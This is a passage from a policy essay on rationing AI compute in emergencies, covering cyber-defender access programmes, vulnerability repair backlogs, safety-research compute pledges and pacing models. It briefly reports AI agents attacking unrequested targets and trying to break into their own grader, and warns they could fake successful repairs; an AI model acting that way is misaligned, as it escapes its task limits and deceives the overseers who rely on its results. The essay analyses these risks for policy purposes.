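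A voluntary agreement on compute could settle how much capability research each lab would suspend, which chips suit which jobs, and how to move a hospital's work from one cloud to another. The companies know these things and the government mostly does not. But while negotiating, the companies might also learn about one another's capacity and customers, or agree on a plan that suits themselves. Hospitals, small cloud companies and independent safety researchers should take part too. The agreement would bind only those who join, so the government might still need to issue a directive to a lab that preferred to keep training while its rivals paused.

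### Putting the military first

The serious ethical objection to using the Act is that it was built for war. The Pentagon is by far its heaviest user and controls the highest rating for its own programmes, so a missile project can go ahead of a hospital, which has no equivalent power. If the Act lapses, the imbalance gets worse, because the military can fall back on the Selective Service Act and related laws to prioritise its own supplies, while civilian agencies have no obvious substitute. Commercial customers come last, whatever they do. A triage officer who always treated soldiers before civilians, however slight the soldiers' wounds, would be hard to defend outside a war.

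Defenders of the Act can reply that no alternative is ready. The Commerce Department has the rules, forms and staff, and thousands of companies know what a rated order is. The Act's definition of national defence already includes critical infrastructure, so the military bias comes partly from habit and from who holds the highest rating. These are good reasons to use the Act in a sudden emergency, but they do little to justify letting its two ratings decide who gets the chips.

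Commerce could instead use the Act to order a set-aside, which would require cloud companies to hold back a fixed amount of capacity. It could divide that capacity in advance between military needs, civilian cyber defence, critical services and urgent safety tests, and let someone outside the Pentagon rank the requests within each civilian share. No president has tried this with compute, and companies would probably challenge it, but it stays much closer to the Act's text than the threat against Anthropic did.

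The EU's Chips Act of 2023 covers a broader list of needs. Once governments have declared a semiconductor crisis, the European Commission can require certain chip makers to prioritise orders for critical sectors, which include health, energy and drinking water as well as defence. The power applies to making chips rather than renting them, so it would do little in the first week of a cyberattack. But it shows that a priority law can name hospitals and water companies from the start, without having to widen the meaning of defence to include them.

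## Early access for cyber defenders in 2026

In 2026, AI companies rather than a government agency chose which defenders got first access to the models best at hacking. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos models in April, and OpenAI built up a larger scheme called Daybreak over the year. Both companies later gave access to many more defenders and paid for some of their use. The defenders found weaknesses much faster than anyone could repair them, so compute was probably not what they lacked most.

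### Anthropic's partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that got access, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them, and does not appear to have published a scoring system or a way to appeal. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

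Organisations then spent two months lobbying for places, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included more power, water and health care organisations. Every new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Justin Beals, who runs a security start-up, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use such tools become "high-value targets" themselves.

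A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky requests, and gave its partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all users. Late in June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). About 100 American organisations reportedly got the model back first (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

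Anthropic widened access again on 6 October, when it opened applications for the three tiers described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). According to Anthropic, Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access tier, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers may apply for Defense Access. A security team outside Glasswing therefore waited six months before it could apply to use a Mythos model directly.

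### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI admitted more organisations, and earlier. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets defenders and gives them models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber through the programme in April and vetted government applicants the same way as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a stronger model. OpenAI released the full version in June, still only to vetted defenders.

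Daybreak now offers two levels of access. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), Daybreak Blue covers ordinary defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for closely supervised work such as authorised attacks to test a client's systems. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. That is ten times the number in Glasswing after its June expansion, although many of the 2,000 probably had only Blue, which uses OpenAI's mainline models.

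OpenAI also changed which defenders it subsidized. When it launched Trusted Access, it offered $10 million in credits to teams with a "proven track record" of repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, instead offers $1 billion over six months to defenders with few resources, including water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program starts in the United States. A week later, OpenAI offered Blue at half price to every verified American government body, including local and tribal ones. The form in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee money, access or any particular timing.

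Anthropic's criterion resembles the principle of greatest total benefit, since it favoured the software that the most people rely on. OpenAI's September offer is closer to helping the worst off. Both are reasonable, but they favour very different organisations. A rural water utility, for example, would be near the front of OpenAI's queue but would have had no chance of joining Glasswing in April.

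### Dangerous models and expensive ones

A defender could fail to get one of these models because the company thought it too dangerous to share, or because there was not enough money or compute to run it. These reasons are easy to confuse because each company handles vetting and credits in the same programme. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the defender would have got access if the company had twice as many chips.

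Scarce compute mostly doesn't explain why Mythos was restricted in the spring. Anthropic's stated reason was that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The June shutdown also had nothing to do with capacity, since the chips still worked. When Fable 5 blocks a hospital's request to test its own defences, it passes the request to another model, so the refusal saves little compute.

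Capacity does matter once a defender has access. Partners who had used up their credits would pay $25 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives prices of $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the latest version. A scan of a hospital group's software that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would have cost $3,750 at the original price and would cost $1,200 now. A faster mode costs twice as much, so even among vetted defenders, those who can pay more get their answers sooner.

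OpenAI's $1 billion may not represent many chips. At the late-2026 rate of about $10 per chip per hour, it would pay for roughly 23,000 chips for six months, a small share of what OpenAI was already using a year earlier. The comparison is crude, because a large lab pays less for chips, part of the money is for training and support, and the price of credits presumably includes some profit. Still, a leading lab seems able to spare this much compute without an emergency plan.

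Lehane made a similar distinction in his letter to Congress on strategic compute, arguing that defence needs both the strongest models and secure chips to run them. Freeing 10,000 chips for a water utility achieves little if nobody has cleared the utility to use the model. Vetting needs people and time but hardly any compute, so companies should vet the most likely defenders before a crisis.

AI companies can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that a user who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert has much less opportunity for misuse than one who can give the model any instruction. Business customers can now have Mythos scan code they own in this way. OpenAI does something similar through security firms, which keep control of the model and use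 it for their clients. Going through one of these firms is probably the quickest way to reach a small hospital in an emergency, if the hospital is already a client.

### More flaws found than repaired

The models do find flaws. In the first weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 400 serious flaws in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. By October the partners' total had reached 129,000 verified findings, according to the blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), which rightly adds that verifying a flaw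 is different from fixing it.

The best public record of repairs covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The May figures below come from a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from the May update. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
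| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if no more arrived. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, since Anthropic misses some repairs and a few reports are wrong or concern harmless bugs. But a repair only protects people once it is installed.

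A shortage of people slows almost every step. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them, but fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report them all. Maintainers then have to understand each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing. Several told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. Unreported findings also become outdated. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

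Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* was blunter. It complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details, and it denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about patching is still largely fair. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about withheld details by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it did not change the details. On Mythos's abilities, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. That is evidence of unusual skill at attacking networks rather than at finding flaws in code.

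OpenAI tries to spare maintainers some of the work through Patch the Planet, a project in which paid researchers check the findings, remove duplicates and test repairs before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the researchers and models identified 858 issues across 41 projects and produced 263 repairs. Maintainers accepted 143 of the repairs, or about one for every six issues. This looks a little better than Anthropic's record, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts issues before anyone has validated them.

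More compute would help with some of this. A model can reproduce a suspected flaw, draft a repair and run thousands of tests on it, which leaves less for a volunteer to do. Compute helps most where an organisation has staff who can change the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. But using more compute to scan volunteer projects would mainly lengthen a list that nobody has time to read. For those projects, another million dollars would probably do more good as wages than as credits, though Anthropic's original offer put 25 times as much into credits as into donations.

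In a sudden crisis, though, chips could be the limit on defenders' work for a few days. If attackers are using one flaw, thousands of organisations need to know at once whether they have it, and they will probably drop other work to repair it.

### Whom a defender protects

The argument for putting defenders first rests on their instrumental value, like the argument for vaccinating nurses early. A team that repairs widely used software protects people who have never heard of the team. Anthropic's first choices fit this argument fairly well. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and a repair to it helps every hospital that installs the repair, whereas giving the same model to one hospital might protect only that hospital.

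The comparison with nurses is weaker for some of the other partners. A nurse treats whoever comes in, but a bank that scans its own code mainly protects its own customers. A security company may protect only those who pay, and early access gives it an advantage over its competitors. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" for this reason. These differences are another reason to rank tasks rather than organisations.

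Protection also reaches people late or not at all. A small hospital may run equipment too old to take an update, or have nobody free to install it. Publishing a fix can even put that hospital in more danger for a while, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic itself warns that models like Mythos shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Local governments have similar problems. OpenAI's help for American water systems was useful, but it came only after attacks. The company offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in credits, and their staff were able to repair systems while the water kept running.

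The early arrangement served volunteer maintainers worst, because it brought them more reports before it brought most of them better tools. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. The instrumental argument for early access depends on these few people, so by that argument they should have been among the first to get access.

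Defenders in other countries also risked losing access to American models. Glasswing's foreign members lost Mythos in June because of an American order, and American organisations were the first to get it back. OpenAI had agreements by then with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU bodies, but its subsidised access still started in the United States. A foreign power grid that relies on an American model for its defence could lose it during an attack.

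The companies have replied to most of these complaints. In May, Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company changed its rules to let partners share findings more widely. Anthropic defends limited access as a way to prevent misuse, but accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such models. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) admitted that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough, and announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure. OpenAI says that defensive capability "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and that its $1 billion is going first to where the gap is greatest.

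The risk of misuse is a good reason to admit few organisations at first, but it does not help decide which ones, since a careful hospital network may be no more likely than a bank to let the model leak. Bodies that serve many small organisations would have been strong early candidates. OpenAI is now running a pilot with one, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies in the United States, including hospitals, schools and utilities. Anthropic was still taking applications itself in October, though it had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. That would reduce the conflict of interest in letting a seller choose who gets its product first.

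### What security experts ranked first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether compute is what defenders need most. It draws on interviews with senior people in AI and security, followed by a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. The importance score averages the experts' ratings, and the cost-effectiveness score weighs importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing.

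| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A shared library of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Standards for expert attack tests on AI systems |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects models while they run | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents |
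| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studies of how an AI might attack its own host systems |

Only information sharing and the framework for AI agents made the top ten on both lists. The national deterrence strategy came first for importance but did not make the cost-effectiveness list, so people could agree about what matters and still disagree about what to fund. Averages also hide disagreement between individuals, and in a group this small a few strong opinions can move an item several places. Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells the kind of attack tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias.

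The ranking covers AI security in general, including how labs protect their own models, so it does not establish how much compute defenders should get. But neither list includes more compute for defenders as a priority. Several of the listed priorities, such as incident plans and shared guidance, need almost no chips and would help defenders make better use of any chips they got in an emergency.

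### How long a head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have similar models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and their developers can't vet those users or cut off their access. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

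If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between early October and early November. The lag could be longer after an unusually big advance, and a skilled attacker might steal a model sooner. The estimate is still worrying because six months was nowhere near long enough to fix the flaws that had been found. As of 2 November, maintainers were known to have repaired only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

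Each new model also gives its first users another head start. Mythos 5.2 is again available only to vetted users, and Glasswing's original members kept their privileged access when the programme changed. This could make a temporary advantage permanent, with the same large companies always half a year ahead of everyone else. A company that restricts a model should therefore set an end date from the start, perhaps six months away, and extend it only if it can show that downloadable models are still well behind. It should also make a new choice of first users for each model.

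Defenders' priority for chips should end much sooner than that. During an attack, a day or two may be enough to find out who has the flaw and test a repair. Once a team has confirmed more flaws than its engineers can fix in a week, any additional chips should go to someone else.

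## Compute for AI safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team doing that research, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to that share. So safety research can lose its compute even without an emergency. Several proposals from 2026 would protect it, mostly by taking compute from capability research, which is also the best place to take chips from in an emergency. But only a small part of safety research can help within days, and that part should get much higher priority than the rest.

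### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised the work 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it received far less through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute.

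OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In a letter later that year, it described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety rather than to this one team. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most in the fourth year. The words "to date" also fixed the amount while OpenAI kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips. If the team had received all of them at once and kept them, it would have had about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and just over 1%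 by the end of 2025. The amount would be larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

Kahn's sources also thought the team had depended on Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to argue for its chips. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the problem had existed from the start. A share of compute that depends on one executive's influence is a weak guarantee. A firmer pledge would specify the total from which the percentage is calculated, the period it covers, and who outside the research leadership can check it.

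### What labs spend now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on how much compute goes to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research and development, a separate category that may overlap with safety work, took about 12%.

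One week may not be typical, since a single large training run can change the shares. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic normally plans its compute as one pool rather than job by job. The 6% is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research took about 70% of Anthropic's total, safety took a little over 4%. At the company's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, that share would cost roughly $18 million a week.

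A low share does not necessarily mean that a lab neglects safety. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. A researcher may spend a week reading a model's answers and use hardly any chips. But this doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety researchers had as much compute as they could use well.

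Outsiders can't work out the figure from published papers either. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* explains that labs publish little of their work on making leading models more capable, so counting papers would overstate safety's share. For comparison, Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

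### Who would give up compute

In 2026 several groups proposed "pacing" AI, which means slowing the most dangerous work without stopping everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its version in August. As Gan describes it, the plan would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which models a lab could use for its own research, and cap risk each month. Capability research would get only the compute left after those minimums were met.

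Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate how large such a change could be. Romeo Dean also worked on the August plan. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a lab's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while customers end up with 51%. For a lab as large as OpenAI at the end of 2025, the 46-point cut would free the equivalent of about 780,000 H100s, most of which would go to customers rather than safety researchers.

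The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that officials first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research. The lab could use them to serve customers, build new applications, make models safer or make society more resilient. Only the riskiest part of capability research would lose compute, and only if the risks appeared.

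In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasises time more than chips. He argues that slowing models' progress by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make models safer. This would slow capability research at all the leading labs. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

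OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting capability directly. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each lab would commit not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan warns that this measure misses whatever the model learns afterwards. The proposal avoids the need to sort jobs into "safety" and "capability", but it does not guarantee safety researchers any compute.

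None of these plans is law. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring and audits, but according to Gan, it does not specify how much compute should go to safety.

### Should customers or research pay?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers one lab during an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At the start, 50% of the lab's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

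The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the danger grows with every month that an AI model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that multiplies all later danger by *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>, so knowledge gained early protects for longer. Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so tripling that share speeds up learning by only about 37%.

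A regulator chooses the shares of compute but caps customers' losses. In the main scenario, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. That value rises with the square root of their compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reaches the cap. The compute taken from them goes to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 14.8%.

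| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The last plan is the best constant one if customers can never use more than 45% of the compute.

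Taking compute from research also gives safety researchers more time. Progress depends on the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves research's share works at about 71% of its former speed and finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay would be longer if the lab's stock of chips were not growing. The most capable models arrive about four months later, but the lab also runs each earlier model for longer, which adds some danger. On Gan's main assumptions, what safety researchers learn in the extra time outweighs that added danger, and taking a percentage point of compute from research removes 25% more danger than taking one from customers.

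However, slowing capability research also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that this research will free up when the takeoff period ends. If customers can use all of those chips, their share of compute will jump to 95%, and delaying that jump deprives them of a lot of service. In that case, taking compute from research removes about a quarter less danger per unit of lost service than taking it from customers directly. If customers can use none of the freed chips, taking compute from research removes about a third more.

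If customers can use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below 63.5% the reverse is true, and at exactly 63.5% the two are equal. The share customers can use depends on practical matters, such as whether a data centre built for training also works well for serving customers.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, however many chips customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes spending on free users,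 so research's share could be below 64%. Taking compute from research also does less harm if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of their services, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

These results depend on the scenario and are not forecasts. The starting probability of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that careful regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set the assumed productivity of safety research, so anyone who thinks safety research is less productive should expect a smaller benefit.

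If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the best plan paid for by customers reduces it to 14%. This adds little independent support for the plan, since Gan reruns the same calculation with less initial danger. In both cases the plan removes about half of the cumulative danger. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues at full strength, a constant plan similar to the second in the table leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

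### From 18 months to six days

The best reason in Gan's model for taking compute from customers almost disappears in an emergency that lasts six days. If a lab stopped all capability research for the first six days of the takeoff period, Gan's formulas imply that the period would end only about two days later than it otherwise would, because the lab would make up much of the lost work once it had more chips. Customers, including some hospitals, would be affected immediately if they lost compute for those six days. The lab should therefore take chips from capability research first.

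The benefit of a short burst of general safety research is small too. If the lab gave all the compute used for capability research to safety research for the six days, the same formulas suggest that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. Anyone who accepts the scenario should want that reduction, but they could get most of it by doing the work next month, so it isn't a good reason to put general safety research ahead of a water system that is failing tonight.

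A pause of this length is practical, at least sometimes. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei says that in this incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. Pausing research makes chips available, but someone still has to decide who will use them.

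### Research that takes years

Amodei hopes for large gains from an extra year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) responds to a later Amodei essay and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. On either view, a week's delay does little harm to most safety research. It may do more harm to a company that has to deliver software that week.

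The delays can add up, though. Kahn's sources say Superalignment was short of compute in one ordinary budget after another, not because of a single crisis. If safety research loses its chips in every emergency and every busy quarter, the long-term work may never get done. A small guaranteed minimum of compute would protect it better than a high rank in an emergency. If even the minimum has to stop for a few days, the lab should replace the lost chip-hours by a fixed date, taking them from its capability research.

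Some safety research can produce results quickly. IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent about five to seven days on an open safety problem. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans.

Extra compute probably helps most when researchers can measure success, as they could in that experiment. During an emergency, they may first need a day or two to reproduce the fault in the suspect model, and a few good engineers could matter more than thousands of chips at that stage. Once they have a reliable test, hundreds of agents can try possible fixes. A fix that works on small models may still fail on a large one, so the officer allocating chips should reserve some to test the fix on the real system.

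Someone also has to check the agents' results. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into their own grader, and agents that did the same in an emergency could make a failed repair look successful. An emergency team should have a different company's model repeat its most important tests, even though this uses more chips. It should not rely on the suspect model to investigate itself.

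### Safety work that improves the product

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents and help the lab sell a better coding assistant. Many projects have both effects, so the label "safety research" is easy to misuse. Cloud companies can often tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

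Dean and Larsen propose counting any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Labs would log every job, publish how they divided their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects they had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the figures. This strict rule would stop labs from classing capability work as safety research because it has some safety benefit, but it could also deny chips to useful safety work because of a small commercial benefit.

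Auditing also has limits. Dean and Larsen think their stronger measures could keep the error to about 6% when a company is trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that non-capability research receives in their example without pacing. It would therefore be easier for auditors to catch a lab that secretly continued most of its capability research than to confirm that its safety team had received its full share.

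If safety work also advances capability, slowing capability research causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could justify more safety research. In Gan's main test, not knowing it could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Without this overlap, uncertainty about how well safety research works added at most 0.15 points. These figures compare simple constant plans within the same scenario, but they suggest that officials should spend more effort checking what "safety" projects do than forecasting how productive they will be.

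Automation will not necessarily favour safety either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls it an open question whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety. An officer who gives a lab 50,000 chips for automated safety research could inadvertently speed up the lab's next product.

A narrower rule than Dean and Larsen's might work in an emergency. A job would qualify if it tests or repairs a model already in use and someone outside the lab receives the results. The lab could not use the emergency chips to train a new model for sale. It might still learn something commercially useful, but that is acceptable if the job is to find out whether a grid operator's AI system is safe.

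### Choosing between projects

Even an honest officer would have trouble choosing the best projects. Doctors can check a survival score against what happened to patients, but there seems to be no similar record of which safety projects later prevented harm. Gan notes that testing the model's predictions would require measuring how much particular safety work reduces danger, which a count of publications would not show.

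AI models may not yet be able to rank safety projects well. IFP finds signs that they are quickly getting better at deciding which experiments are worth trying, but considers the evidence less clear than for writing code. A cloud company should therefore not leave this ranking to its latest model during a crisis.

Human experts may agree on which projects will succeed and still be wrong, because they can all be following the same fashion. They can probably reject weak proposals but not put thirty decent ones in exact order. It would be more sensible to give several different approaches enough chips for a first result than to rely on such a ranking. Teams with results could then ask for more, although a team without results after a day might be working on a harder part of the problem.

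The difficulty of predicting which projects will succeed matters less for urgent tests, because the officer can judge how important the question is instead. Testing a suspect model for a backdoor is worthwhile even if the test will probably find nothing, because a negative result from a good test may let a hospital keep its system on.

### Should all safety research have the same rank?

On the second day of an emergency, two safety research teams might each request 2,000 chips. The first team wants them for eight hours to find out whether the faulty AI system on a power grid will fail again, and whether three other models have the same fault. The second wants to study how future models might deceive their trainers. The second project might eventually prevent more harm, but only the first can help the grid operator, who has to decide that night whether to switch to manual control.

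A request should therefore count as emergency research if somebody will use the result to make a decision before the emergency ends. It should have the same priority as whatever that decision protects. A test that a grid operator will use to decide whether to disconnect its AI system should rank with the power grid, and a test of a repair to widely used software with defensive security. This priority is based on instrumental value, the same argument that supports vaccinating nurses early, and it ends once the decision-maker has the answer.

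Research for later emergencies should rank below urgent repairs and critical services, but it should keep its guaranteed minimum if possible. That minimum need not be large, since even 1% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to 17,000 H100s. Capability research should stop before this work does, because developing stronger models while pausing research on controlling them would make the next emergency more likely.

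One objection to splitting safety research in this way is that nobody knows in advance which long-term project will be needed. A method for reading a model's internal activity might take five years to develop and then reveal a backdoor in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for funding such work generously in normal times, but a much weaker one for giving the project more chips on the second day of a crisis, when the method still doesn't work. If the researchers think the method is ready, they can apply to use it on the suspect model, and that job would qualify as emergency research.

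Labs will also be tempted to call everything urgent. The officer can ask each team what decision its result will inform, who will make it and when the answer would come too late to be useful, and then phone the decision-maker. A team studying future deception would struggle to name anyone. So would some honest teams, particularly if they suspect a danger that no official has noticed yet. Setting aside a few hundred chips for such warnings, and quickly reviewing the first results, would use little compute and might reveal that the emergency is larger than anyone thought.

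## Critical services and commercial customers: lessons from the Texas power cuts

In February 2021 Texas utilities had to cut power to millions of people at short notice. They had lists of customers whose power should stay on, including hospitals and police stations, but the lists left out most of the gas facilities that fuelled the state's power stations. A compute plan could easily repeat this mistake, because a hospital may get its AI through two or three software companies that look like ordinary commercial customers. American phone companies have used a better method since the late 1980s, in which a priority label follows a service from one supplier to the next. Texas now requires large new data centres to accept power cuts, so a very cold night could cause a compute shortage.

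### Cutting 20,000 megawatts

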